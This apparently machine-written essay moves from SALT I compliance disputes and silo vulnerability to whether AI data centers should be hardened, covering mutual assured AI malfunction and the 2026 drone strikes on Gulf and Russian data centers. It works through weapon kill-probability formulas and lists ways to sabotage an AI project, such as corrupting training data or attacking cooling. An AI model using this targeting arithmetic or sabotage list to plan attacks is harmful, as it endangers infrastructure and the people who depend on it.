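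The Americans still worried that the Soviet Union could convert its control silos to hold missiles. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, thought that workers could tear out the inside of a control silo and install a missile in about six months. If the Soviet Union built control silos for its whole ICBM force, it would have about 150 of them. Ford asked whether the United States wouldn't notice such a conversion, but censors removed the answer from the minutes. Carl Duckett of the CIA said that Senator Henry Jackson, a leading critic of SALT, wanted proof that the silos contained no missiles. Duckett said the CIA could not get that proof.

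The United States suggested that the Soviet Union destroy the old control facilities or fit a different kind of door to the new silos, but the Soviet Union did neither. In early 1977, after more discussion and another review of the intelligence, the United States closed the matter, concluding that the silos were in use as control facilities. As far as the published accounts show, it had not found any feature that ruled out conversion.

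The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) is a useful check on the official account because it is generally hostile to that account. It describes features that the control silos shared with launchers, including a cylindrical shape, a door that could blow away and similar suspension equipment. Even so, it says it is implausible that the Soviet Union would have risked installing 150 illegal missiles, knowing that the United States would notice. It leaves open whether the Soviet Union had properly dismantled the old control facilities.

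This case also casts doubt on the American count of Soviet launchers. About 90 Soviet silos were under construction when the two countries signed the agreement, and the United States included all of them in its total of 1,618, the best-known number in SALT I. According to Connor's file, American analysts later decided that some of these were probably also control facilities. The total was therefore probably too high, because satellites could not show what the holes were for.

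### Nets, covers and a rubber submarine

During 1974 the Soviet Union began to hide more of its work on strategic weapons. The United States raised this in the commission in early 1975 and gave three examples: concealment at missile test ranges, a cover over equipment at a missile-defense test range, and covers over sections of submarine hulls in shipyards. It worried that concealment would keep growing until it prevented the United States from verifying the agreement, though it did not claim that any of these examples had done so.

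The Soviet side denied any growing pattern of concealment, saying that its shipyards had always worked this way and that American yards also used covers extensively. By April 1975, American analysts had concluded that some of the activity had stopped and that the pattern was no longer expanding, so the United States closed the discussion. The Heritage Foundation reasonably questioned this wording, because if concealment was no longer expanding, some of it was presumably continuing.

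Ford's advisers had trouble saying which rule the Soviet Union was breaking. Duckett noted that nets like the ones in their photographs had been in place before SALT I, so the Soviet Union could call them an existing practice. Colby then showed a picture of a rubber dummy submarine and said they had once caught one with a bend in it. Kissinger said he did not know what this violated.

A clearer case came in early 1977, when satellites photographed a large net over a silo that was being converted at a test range. The United States could point to a specific limit, since SALT I capped the growth in a silo's dimensions and nobody could check them under a net. The Soviet Union replied that the agreement did not apply to this activity, but later removed the net.

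The United States was reducing the size of its own shelters at about the same time. It argued that a covering that hid work at a silo, as the net did, could damage trust. The Soviet Union had been making much the same argument about the Minuteman shelters for four years.

Graybeal thought the negotiators were smart not to define deliberate concealment too precisely. If an agreement lists exactly what a country may not do, he argued, its engineers can design around the list. General language lets the other side challenge anything it finds suspicious. He was thinking especially of telemetry, the radio data that a missile sends back during a test flight. A list of the signals that the Soviet Union must not hide would have revealed which ones the United States could use.

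This argument works well for a country that expects to make most of the complaints. But the same loose wording let the Soviet Union challenge the Minuteman shelters, and the United States could not point to a sentence that clearly permitted them. The Heritage Foundation took nearly the opposite view from Graybeal, arguing that the exemption for current practices "virtually invites circumvention". The cases partly support both views. The vague wording let each side press the other to remove its covers, but it provided no way to decide who was right, so the result depended on how much each government wanted the next treaty.

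### The SS-19

The Soviet Union began testing the SS-19 in April 1973 and was deploying it by early 1975. The missile replaced the SS-11, the largest light missile in service when the two sides signed SALT I. The Heritage Foundation gives the SS-11's volume as 69 cubic meters and the SS-19's as about 100, an increase of roughly 45 percent. Article II banned turning light launchers into heavy ones, but the United States could object to the SS-19 only on the basis of its own unilateral statement about what counted as heavy.

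Duckett told Ford that the Soviet Union had deepened some silos by 15 percent but had also narrowed them, so their volume had fallen. The bigger missile fitted because it used the space better. Kissinger concluded that this was legal and noted that the MX, a planned American missile, could exploit the same loophole. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, found it ironic that a large new American missile would violate the US statement, which the United States had accepted, while the SS-19 violated nothing the Soviet Union had accepted. He said unilateral statements "make you feel good, but not much else".

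The participants also disagreed about the limit on silo dimensions. Kissinger admitted at the meeting that the two sides had never settled whether 15 percent applied in every direction or only in one. Yet Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the agreement, testified in 1972 that the background made clear that an owner could enlarge only one dimension by 15 percent, or possibly both by smaller amounts, but not both by the full 15 percent. The Soviet Union apparently stayed within even Nitze's stricter reading and still fitted a much larger missile.

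Graybeal told the Senate committee that "no one should have dreamed" that the silo limit would stop the SS-19. The limit was meant to keep the very large SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, and it did. He thought the Soviet Union had refused to define a heavy missile because it already knew how big the SS-19 would be.

The United States brought the matter to the commission in early 1975. That April, the two sides deferred it to the SALT II negotiators, who were already working on a definition. Graybeal approved because he thought a country that bargained over one issue in two places was likely to "buy the same horse twice". SALT II resolved the dispute by accepting the SS-19 as a light missile.

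### Old launchers that had to go

**Late dismantling.** SALT I let the Soviet Union build more than 740 submarine missile tubes if it scrapped an older launcher for each extra tube. In July 1974 the two governments signed detailed dismantling procedures that the commission had drafted. The owner had to finish dismantling the old launcher within four months of the new submarine's first sea trial, and repairing the launcher had to take at least as long as building a new one.

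The Soviet Union was required to have dismantled 51 launchers by early 1976, but it had not finished dismantling 41 of them. The United States planned to complain, but the Soviet side admitted the problem first and promised to finish by 1 June. It also agreed not to send more submarines with replacement tubes on sea trials until it had finished. According to the State Department, it kept both promises.

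The columnist Jack Anderson disputed this account in September 1979. Citing CIA documents, he wrote that the Soviet Union had falsely declared the work finished in June and had not completed it until October. The CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction*, dated 29 October 1976, describes Soviet dismantling efforts as continuing. This does not prove Anderson's charge, because new submarines kept adding to the list of launchers to be dismantled. The State Department acknowledged "minor procedural discrepancies" at some sites but said that none of the launchers could fire a missile or return to service quickly.

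Graybeal called this the only clear Soviet violation he knew of, and he meant a violation of the commission's procedures. He did not think the Soviet Union had ever had more working launchers than the agreement allowed. Muskie doubted that one could so neatly separate violating the procedures from violating the agreement, since the procedures existed to carry out the agreement.

In a rare case, the same process produced a Soviet declaration that was more accurate than American intelligence. In 1975 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to report that it was 6 tubes over the 740 mark. It reported 23 over, and American analysts then confirmed the higher number. The Soviet Union had already begun to dismantle 34 old launchers, so it was not in violation.

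Both countries also had a reason to let satellites see what they had dismantled. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* recounts that during the 1970s, the US Navy laid out pieces of its scrapped submarines on docks so that the Soviet Union could photograph them. The Navy kept doing so after SALT I expired in 1977, and the Soviet Union did much the same.

**Atlas and Titan I.** In early 1975, the Soviet Union asked about 177 Atlas and Titan I missile launchers that the United States had retired by the end of 1966. It noted that the Americans had not dismantled them as thoroughly as the 1974 procedures required. The United States answered that neither the agreement nor the procedures covered launchers retired years earlier, but it still supplied information about their condition and took some photographs. According to Connor's file, more than 85 percent of the sites were no longer under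 government control, and Senator Frank Church said that somebody in Idaho was storing pesticides in one.

Discussion in the commission stopped in mid-1975, and SALT II explicitly excluded the 177 launchers. Graybeal thought that the Soviet Union had never really worried about them and had raised the issue partly to match American complaints with one of its own. He said Soviet officials could have read the county property records or driven to the sites and looked. Buchheim agreed but added that they would never admit that a treaty allowed verification through press reports, such as those in *Time* magazine.

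### Disputes about missile defense

Several complaints arose under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the other half of SALT I. Graybeal considered the one about the SA-5 the most important of all the American complaints. The SA-5 was a Soviet air-defense system with sites across the country. Converting it to shoot down missiles as well could have given the Soviet Union a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty banned. In 1973 and 1974 the United States detected an SA-5 radar apparently tracking ballistic missiles during tests. It complained in February 1975, and the activity stopped within weeks.

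| Complaint | Raised by | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| SA-5 radar tracking missiles in tests | United States | Soviet Union denied a violation; the tracking stopped |
| New ABM radar on the Kamchatka Peninsula | United States | Both sides agreed that Kamchatka was a permitted test range |
| Inaccurate report that extra ABM test launchers were gone | United States | United States asked for accurate reports in future |
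| Radar on Shemya Island, Alaska | Soviet Union | United States explained its purpose |
| Unfinished ABM radar at Malmstrom, Montana | Soviet Union | United States showed photographs from before and after dismantling |
| New early-warning radars on the US coasts | Soviet Union | United States supplied technical details |

### Critics' charges and the official findings

Melvin Laird, Nixon's secretary of defense during the SALT I talks, wrote in *Reader's Digest* in December 1977 that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties. Graybeal thought Laird had exaggerated. Buchheim wrote to the Senate committee that in every case, either the Soviet Union had stopped what it was doing or the United States had later learned enough to stop worrying.

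A list of alleged violations in the CIA's archive includes the SS-19, the late dismantling, the control silos and the growth in concealment, all of which the State Department also covers. On most of these, critics and officials agreed about what the Soviet Union had built but disagreed about whether it had broken a rule, and especially about whether the American unilateral statements counted as rules. The officials had the better case on the text of the agreement, because the Soviet Union had openly refused to accept the definition of a heavy missile. The critics had a stronger argument when they said that Congress in 1972 had understood the agreement to be stricter than the one the Soviet Union had signed.

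A few of the disagreements were about facts. The list also includes a charge that the Soviet Union kept 18 SS-9s ready for use at a test range. The State Department's report does not discuss this charge. Critics and officials disagreed about bright infrared signals that American satellites recorded in 1975. The State Department attributed them to fires from broken gas pipelines and said the events had not affected American monitoring. The Heritage Foundation, drawing on *Aviation Week*, said the signals were 10 to 1,000 times too strong for a fire and suspected experiments with lasers meant to degrade the satellites' sensors. There is too little published evidence to settle either question.

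The official record would omit any Soviet violations that the satellites missed, and it preserves the Soviet arguments mainly in summaries by American officials. Those officials also had political reasons to avoid a fight. At the 1975 meeting, for example, Kissinger warned that Jackson was using compliance to build a case against the next agreement. And seven years of dealings between two countries with good satellites of their own provide little evidence of how the same rules would work among many states, or for a state that had no satellites.

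Graybeal did not believe that the Soviet Union would sign an agreement that it had to break to meet its military goals. If he was right, it complied with the silo rules partly because it did not need more silos.

### More warheads in the same silos

Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, later told the Boston public broadcaster WGBH that the Soviet Union had not built a single silo since 1972. He must have meant missile silos, since the Soviets had built the control silos. He added that both countries had built a lot of warheads.

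According to the data base that the two governments agreed on for SALT II, the United States still had 1,054 ICBM launchers in June 1979, 550 of them for missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet Union had 1,398, 608 of them for missiles with MIRVs. The Soviet total had fallen mainly because the country had replaced old launchers with missile tubes on submarines.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
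| ICBM launchers, 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| ICBM launchers, June 1979 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Separately aimed ICBM warheads, 1972 | about 1,150 | about 1,600 |
| Separately aimed ICBM warheads, 1979 | about 2,150 | about 3,200 or more |

The warhead figures are rough calculations. The 1979 US figure is based on three warheads for each of the 550 Minuteman IIIs and one for each of the other 504 missiles. The 1972 Soviet figure is based on one warhead per launcher because the Soviet Union had not yet deployed any ICBMs with MIRVs. SALT II lists Soviet missiles with four, six and ten warheads, but the 1979 Soviet figure is based on only four for each of the 608 launchers. Some of those launchers may have held single-warhead versions, but the six- and ten-warhead missiles probably more than made up for them.

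Smith had pushed Nixon to ban MIRVs and regretted not pushing harder. He said the United States had proposed a ban in 1970 with conditions it knew the Soviet Union would reject. The American military did not want to give up a technology in which it was far ahead. Smith warned at the time that the Soviet Union would eventually build MIRVs too, and that Americans would then complain that their silos were vulnerable.

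The Department of Defense's *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld* describes the fear in the mid-1970s that a couple of hundred large, accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs could destroy the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. In 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1.5 ICBM warheads for every American ICBM launcher. By 1979 it had at least three, without having built any additional missile silos.

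## What theory and calculation say about protecting a target

The ratio of Soviet warheads to American silos does not by itself show how many silos would have survived an attack, because warheads miss, and a near miss may leave a silo working. Analysts estimate a silo's chances with a short formula, which Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, sets out along with its limits:

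Chance that one warhead destroys the silo = 1 − 0.5^((LR / CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo. CEP, or circular error probable, is the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads land, so a smaller CEP means a more accurate missile.

### One warhead against one silo

The formula assumes that misses scatter evenly in all directions and follow a bell curve. By definition, half the warheads land more than one CEP from the target. About 6 percent (0.5⁴) land more than two CEPs away, and about 0.2 percent (0.5⁹) land more than three CEPs away.

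If a warhead's lethal radius is twice its CEP, it has a 94 percent chance of destroying the silo. Lethal radius falls roughly with the cube root of hardness, so making the silo eight times as hard halves the radius and cuts the chance to 50 percent. The attacker can restore the 94 percent chance by halving the CEP, so a twofold improvement in accuracy cancels an eightfold increase in hardness.

The cube root comes from the physics of the blast. A standard approximation for a nuclear explosion at ground level is:

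P = 3300 × Y/r³ + 192 × √(Y/r³)

P is the peak overpressure in psi, Y is the energy of the explosion in megatons, and r is the distance in thousands of feet. At the pressures that threaten a silo, the first term is much larger than the second, so pressure falls roughly with the cube of distance. The distance at which the explosion produces a given pressure therefore grows roughly with the cube root of its energy. Doubling a missile's accuracy has about the same effect as increasing the warhead's energy eightfold.

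The actual hardening of the Minuteman silos was close to the eightfold example. Builder, Kephart and Laupa (1975), in *The U.S. ICBM Force*, a RAND Corporation report for the Air Force, describe a program to raise the silos from about 300 psi to about 2,000. Putting those figures into the two formulas, with a 550-kiloton warhead and a CEP of 250 meters (a 1983 estimate for the best Soviet missiles), gives the following:

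| | Lethal radius | CEP | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original silo, 300 psi | 590 m | 250 m | 98% |
| Hardened silo, 2,000 psi | 300 m | 250 m | 63% |
| Hardened silo, missile twice as accurate | 300 m | 125 m | 98% |

Accuracy did improve this quickly. According to Builder and colleagues, the first Minuteman missiles of 1962 had a CEP of 5,000 feet, and by 1975 the Minuteman III was down to 1,400 feet. An owner would need silos about 46 times as hard to cancel that improvement. American silos became only 20 times as hard in roughly the same period, going from 100 psi to 2,000 psi. Builder and colleagues concluded that silo hardness would become relatively unimportant if Soviet missiles reached a CEP of 1,000 feet or less.

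Snyder describes several problems with expressing a silo's hardness as a single psi figure. A larger explosion produces a longer pulse of pressure, so a silo might survive 1,000 psi from a 500-kiloton warhead and fail at the same pressure from a one-megaton warhead. Soil type and water content also matter, because the main danger to the missile is ground motion from the blast. The lethal radius is also approximate, since a silo just inside it may survive and one just outside may not. Snyder still considers the simple method a good approximation for nuclear weapons if analysts adjust the hardness for warhead size.

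### Estimates for the Minuteman force

American officials were already arguing in 1972 about whether Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet attack. *SALT II*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's official history, records that the Air Force thought others had grossly exaggerated the danger. The Office of the Secretary of Defense thought the problem could not be solved without limits on the accuracy of Soviet missiles, as the formula also suggests. The National Security Council staff argued that the balance would hold even if the silos became vulnerable, because American submarines could still retaliate.

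In April 1983 the President's Commission on Strategic Forces (1983), which Brent Scowcroft chaired for Ronald Reagan, concluded that the Soviet Union could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of its ICBM force. Seven months later, Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, called the threat greatly exaggerated.

Bunn and Tsipis began with the 63 percent figure for one warhead. If two warheads attack the same silo independently, the chance that both fail is 0.37², or about 14 percent, so the chance of destruction rises to 86 percent. On this arithmetic, 2,000 warheads would destroy nearly 90 percent of 1,000 silos. They then replaced the ideal assumptions one at a time:

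| Assumption about the attack (two warheads per silo) | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% |
| 75 percent of missiles work | 72% |
| The first explosions also interfere slightly with later warheads | 65% |
| Accuracy, reliability, explosive power and silo hardness also turn out unfavorably for the attacker | 45% |

The interference in the third row is called fratricide. A warhead flying at six kilometers per second through the dust cloud of an earlier explosion can burn up or veer off course. The attacker can wait for the larger debris to fall, which takes up to 20 minutes, but the defender may launch the surviving missiles in the meantime.

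Bunn and Tsipis wrote that a silo's hardness was perhaps the attacker's largest uncertainty, because nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear weapon in a test. The United States had little nuclear test data for pressures above 200 psi, a tenth of what a Minuteman silo was supposed to withstand. The 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests kept the United States and the Soviet Union from collecting more, although *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options*, a chapter of a 1981 study for Congress, considered this a minor risk compared with the other technical problems.

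Bunn and Tsipis said that the most anyone could realistically predict was that an attack would destroy between 50 and 90 percent of the force. This is compatible with much of what the commission said, because the commission was describing an attack that the United States had to fear, while Bunn and Tsipis were asking what a Soviet planner could count on. The commission also saw some value in the silos. It recommended putting 100 of the new MX missiles into existing Minuteman silos, partly because the Soviet Union would have had great difficulty destroying the silos and the American bombers at the same time.

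They also agreed that the silos would become more vulnerable. Bunn and Tsipis calculated that Soviet missiles with twice the accuracy would destroy more than 80 percent of the silos, even with some fratricide and bad luck. The commission was impressed by new designs for much harder silos but thought they would only delay the problem by some years. *ICBM vulnerability*, a review of such calculations in the *American Journal of Physics*, predicted that the silos would be vulnerable by the mid-1990s.

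Some non-nuclear weapons are now accurate enough to destroy a missile in its silo. Snyder calculates that an American Tomahawk cruise missile with a CEP of 3 meters, which burrows into the ground beside a silo before it explodes, has a 99.8 percent chance of destroying the missile inside a 1,500-psi silo. The chance is 97.6 percent for a 2,000-psi American silo. These calculations have not been tested, and the second figure falls to 59 percent under the least favorable assumptions.

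The formula with LR and CEP still works for a Tomahawk, although the overpressure formula does not, and it gives a rough idea of what hardening a data center would involve. An essential part of the site, such as a pump house, has a better than even chance against a single weapon with a CEP of 3 meters only if it can survive an explosion 3 meters away. If it has a 50 percent chance of surviving each weapon, it has a 6 percent chance of surviving four.

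### Why protecting missiles can steady a rivalry

Even imperfect protection can be useful if it changes what an attacker expects to gain. The official history defines strategic stability as a condition in which neither side's forces tempt the other to strike first. If each country can destroy most of the other's missiles by attacking first, then in a crisis each has a reason to attack even if it prefers peace, because it expects the other to think the same way. *In defense of silo based ICBMs* (2021), a post on a website about Russian nuclear forces, summarizes this worry as "use them or lose them".

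If the missiles can survive an attack, this pressure eases for both countries. The attacker cannot expect to escape retaliation, and the defender can wait to check whether a warning is real. So the United States could benefit when the Soviet Union hardened its silos, because Soviet leaders would have less reason to launch in a hurry. This is the best strategic argument for allowing hardening under SALT I.

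How much a first strike pays also depends on how many warheads sit in each silo. Hobson (1991), in *The ICBM Basing Question*, measured this with a "price to attack", the number of warheads an attacker uses for each warhead it destroys. A price below 1 is dangerous because the attacker comes out ahead. Hobson assumed two attacking warheads per silo:

| US missiles attacked | Price in ordinary silos | Price in superhard silos |
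|---|---|---|
| One warhead each | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Three warheads each | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Ten warheads each | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The two columns are the same because Hobson assumed a much heavier attack on the superhard silos, with a single 20-megaton warhead on each attacking missile. This assumption somewhat understates the benefit of hardening, since a missile that carries one such warhead could have carried ten smaller ones. But the difference between the rows is large in both columns, and taking nine of the ten warheads off a missile did more for stability than any plausible amount of hardening.

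Spreading missiles among a much larger number of silos also worked well. Hobson put the price at 11 for such a force, which makes the attacker use warheads on empty silos. SALT I ruled this out. *Arms Control Considerations and MX Basing Options* notes that while the treaty's freeze applied, any MX missiles in silos would have had to go into modified Minuteman silos. The President's Commission on Strategic Forces also pointed out that limits on launchers encouraged both sides to build large missiles with many warheads.

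A similar rule for data centers could have the same side effect. If owners can harden and refit existing sites freely but face extra obligations for building new ones, they will tend to add chips to sites everybody already knows about. Hardening a site as large as Colossus 2 makes each attack less likely to succeed, but the added chips make a successful attack more rewarding.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

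According to the best-known strategic argument about attacks on data centers, protecting them is dangerous. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the great powers already hold back one another's AI projects because each can wreck the others'. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

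Their argument starts with what other countries would fear if one country came close to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The leading country might lose control of its system, or it might keep control and use the system to dominate everyone else. Its rivals would find both outcomes intolerable, so they would disable the project before it finished. A government that expects this has little reason to make an open bid for dominance.

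Rivals could act in several ways, and Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them as a ladder:

- spying on the project;
- covert sabotage, such as bribing an insider to corrupt the training data;
- open cyberattacks on the cooling system or a nearby power plant;
- physical attacks on the data center;
- threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because the lower rungs would be enough.

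A government could try to escape these threats by burying its data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and to push total spending into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling would be difficult, and making room later for ten times as many chips would be prohibitively hard. Hackers and insiders could still compromise the project, and saboteurs would have years to interfere with the construction.

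Hendrycks and colleagues nevertheless want governments to agree not to fortify data centers at all. They compare this to the ABM Treaty, the half of SALT I in which the two superpowers agreed to stay vulnerable to each other's missiles. The other half, the Interim Agreement, let each side protect its missiles with concrete. Hendrycks and colleagues think a fortified data center is more like the wide defense that the ABM Treaty prohibited, which might have let one side attack without fear of retaliation.

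If burial costs so much and protects so little, it is not obvious why governments need an agreement against it. The reason given is that even rumors of fortification could convince a rival that someone is about to make a bid for dominance. That is plausible for a huge underground complex, but less so for blast walls around a site that has been running for years.

Hardening in place would also leave most of the escalation ladder intact, because a concrete wall can't stop an attacker from corrupting a training run or stealing a password. By their own account, ordinary hardening against explosions should therefore weaken deterrence only a little. Better computer security would weaken it more, although companies have good reasons to want that too.

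*Against racing to AGI* (2025) develops this point into a criticism. It is sympathetic to mutual deterrence, which it expects to slow AI development down on both sides. But if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival could stop them only by firing missiles at them, and the paper calls this situation "dangerously unstable" because it could lead to nuclear escalation. Physical protection and protection against sabotage therefore have different effects:

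| | Easy to hack or sabotage | Hard to hack or sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposed to missiles** | Rivals have many options short of an attack | Rivals have to choose between missiles and doing nothing |
| **Protected from missiles** | Rivals can still act covertly | Rivals can only threaten something else |

The top right is probably the most dangerous combination, and companies would end up there if they improved their computer security but left their buildings exposed. Hardening the buildings as well would rule out a missile strike, which is the rivals' last direct means of stopping the project. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one fears the project compared with the war.

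*Against racing to AGI* also argues that the targets may not last. As algorithms and chips improve and developers get better at training one system across scattered computers, frontier development will at some point no longer need big data centers. An agreement against fortifying them would then not cover much of what it was meant to keep vulnerable.

*Superintelligence Strategy* partly anticipates both criticisms. On the first, it recommends that governments develop more ways to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack, so that they never have to rely on missiles. On the second, it suggests that AI systems could one day inspect AI projects and report whether they comply without revealing secrets, which would help once development needs fewer computers in one place. It also describes the standoff as temporary. The first answer is weaker than the second because it assumes that attackers will stay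 ahead of defenders, who have a strong incentive to catch up.

### Exposure as an invitation to attack

The facts behind MAIM also support an argument for hardening. If a government believes that a rival's project could soon give the rival lasting dominance, and one missile salvo could stop the project because its site is exposed, the government will be tempted to strike. Hendrycks and colleagues make this argument when they criticize proposals for a single American project to build superintelligence. They write that satellites would easily spot the project's desert compound and that other countries could attack it before the project succeeded.

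They compare this to the early nuclear age. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling the Chinese nuclear program. Neither attack happened, so these cases are evidence of both temptation and restraint.

An attacker would strike a silo because the missile inside might be fired at it within minutes, but it would strike a data center because of something the center may produce in months or years. Protecting a silo gives everyone less reason to hurry, but protecting a data center could give a rival more reason to hurry during the work, because an attack that is possible this year may be impossible once the work is finished. Burying a new site would prolong that pressure for years. Bolting steel screens around an existing site might take weeks, which gives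 a rival much less time to worry and act.

A trained model is also much easier to move than a missile, because once training has finished, the owner can copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) to computers elsewhere. Destroying the original data center then deprives the owner of a lot of computing power but doesn't remove the model. To prevent a particular model from existing, a rival has to act before training ends, and an owner who expects an attack has a reason to finish quickly and make copies. This is a kind of "use them or lose them" problem, which hardening would ease much as it does at a silo.

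The 2026 strikes on data centers in the Gulf show that owners also need protection in ordinary wars, when the attacker may not be trying to stop superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say relatively little about such attacks, and the case for hardening against them is strong whatever one thinks of MAIM.

### A hardened site and a broken agreement

If states adopt a rule that permits hardening and one of them later breaks a limit on AI development, the walls that protected its data centers from a first strike would also protect them from enforcement. A government could comply for years, harden its sites as the rule allows, and then begin a forbidden training run inside them.

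This matters a great deal if enforcement depends on force, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe it must. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write in their criticism of a moratorium on AI development. SALT I is a partial counterexample. Neither government planned to enforce the silo limits by bombing extra silos. If the Soviet Union had built a hundred illegal silos, the United States could have abandoned the agreement and built more of its own. It would have had time to respond, because silos are slow to build and a hundred more missiles would not have given the Soviet Union a decisive advantage.

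That remedy might fail for AI. If a lead of a few months could turn into lasting dominance, a country that found a violation late could not repair the damage by starting its own project. If AI advantages build up slowly or spread quickly to rivals, the SALT remedy would work reasonably well and hardening would have little downside.

The hardness of the site also matters. For both conventional and nuclear explosives, the distance at which a charge produces a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of its size. A charge ten times as large therefore produces the same peak pressure at a bit more than twice the distance. A wall that stops the small warhead on a cheap drone will not necessarily stop a heavy missile, and it offers even less protection against a weapon that penetrates before it explodes. If Snyder is roughly right that a few hundred kilograms of explosive can defeat a missile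 silo, no above-ground computer hall is likely to survive attack by a great power determined to destroy it.

So for sites above ground, the conflict between protection and enforcement is smaller than it first appears. Moderate hardening could stop a militia or a stray drone and still leave the site vulnerable to a great power. But deep burial could put a site out of reach of most non-nuclear weapons, which gives the proposed data center rule a strategic reason to treat buried capacity more strictly than capacity in a hardened building. SALT I did not need this distinction because every silo was underground.

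Declarations would help enforcement too. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) point out in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that deterrence, like a treaty, depends on being able to find a rival's computing power. A government that declares its sites in effect gives its rivals a list of targets. It might refuse to declare them unless it could also protect them, so permission to harden could help make declarations acceptable.

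### Retaliatory weapon or weapons factory

Most of this disagreement comes from different views of what a data center is for. A missile in a silo deters an attack because it can survive one. Someone who sees a data center the same way, for example because it runs systems a country needs to defend itself, will want it to be hard to destroy.

A weapons factory doesn't deter anyone just by surviving, but its products may change the balance of power, and a rival that cannot reach the factory may have to face them. Hendrycks and colleagues see a project to build superintelligence in roughly this way. On that view, the means of retaliation are the hackers, spies and missiles that could disable the project, and the data center has to stay within their reach, so protecting it has the opposite effect from protecting a silo.

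Neither comparison fits a whole data center for long. The same chips can train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next, and many sites do ordinary commercial work that resembles neither a weapon nor a weapons factory. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this and want inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from everyday services, so that rivals leave those services alone. But hardening protects everything that runs at a site, so a government that hardens one to protect services for its hospitals and banks also protects any training run it later starts there.

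## Attacks on data centers and the move to protect them

Iran, Ukraine and Russia attacked data centers in 2026, each during a war that had started for other reasons. These attacks are the best evidence so far of what happens when a weapon hits a data center, and they have led some owners and governments to reconsider how they build them.

### The strikes of 1 March

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed attack drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. American and Israeli airstrikes had killed Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, describes the attack as the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure.

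AWS first blamed falling "objects" that had caused "fire and sparks" at one UAE site, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. It did not confirm the drone strikes until nearly 36 hours after it first reported a disruption, according to The Stack. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes the AWS statement that followed, which said that the strikes had damaged the structures and disrupted the power supply, and that firefighting had caused water damage in some cases.

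The outages affected banking, payments, ride sharing, food delivery and business software, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026) adds that government entities relied on the impaired services.

Accounts of the Bahrain damage differ. AWS described a drone strike "in close proximity" to its site, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris from a nearby strike. Iran said it had targeted the site. The difference matters for hardening because a fairly simple wall can stop fragments, while stopping a direct hit takes much more protection.

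AWS had planned for the loss of one data center, but not of several at once. It divides each region into at least three availability zones, each a group of data centers, and places the zones some distance apart but within 100 kilometers of each other. If one data center fails, others take over its work. This works well for a fire or a power cut, which usually affects one place at a time, but an attacker can choose to hit several. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of the usual backup arrangements to simultaneous damage at several sites.

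Six months later, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. AWS also could not restore data held only in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers had already restored their operations in other regions from backups or surviving copies. Haranas blames the March drones for the losses, but Iran attacked Bahrain again before September, so a few small drones may not have caused all the damage there.

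### Later attacks

| Date (2026) | Site | Owner or user | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Bahrain | AWS | Not disclosed |
| 18 and 21 July | Askar, Bahrain | Batelco, hosting AWS | Damage visible from orbit |
| 24 July | Zallaq, Bahrain | AWS | Damage visible from orbit |
| 8 October | Sasovo, Russia | Yandex | Fire; operations suspended |
| 9 October | Kaluga, Russia | Yandex | Parts of the campus offline |
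| 11 October | Vladimir, Russia | Yandex | Not disclosed |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Russia | Sberbank | No disruption, according to Sberbank |
| 18 October | St. Petersburg, Russia | VKontakte | Not disclosed |
| 19 October | Ukraine | Datagroup | Equipment destroyed |

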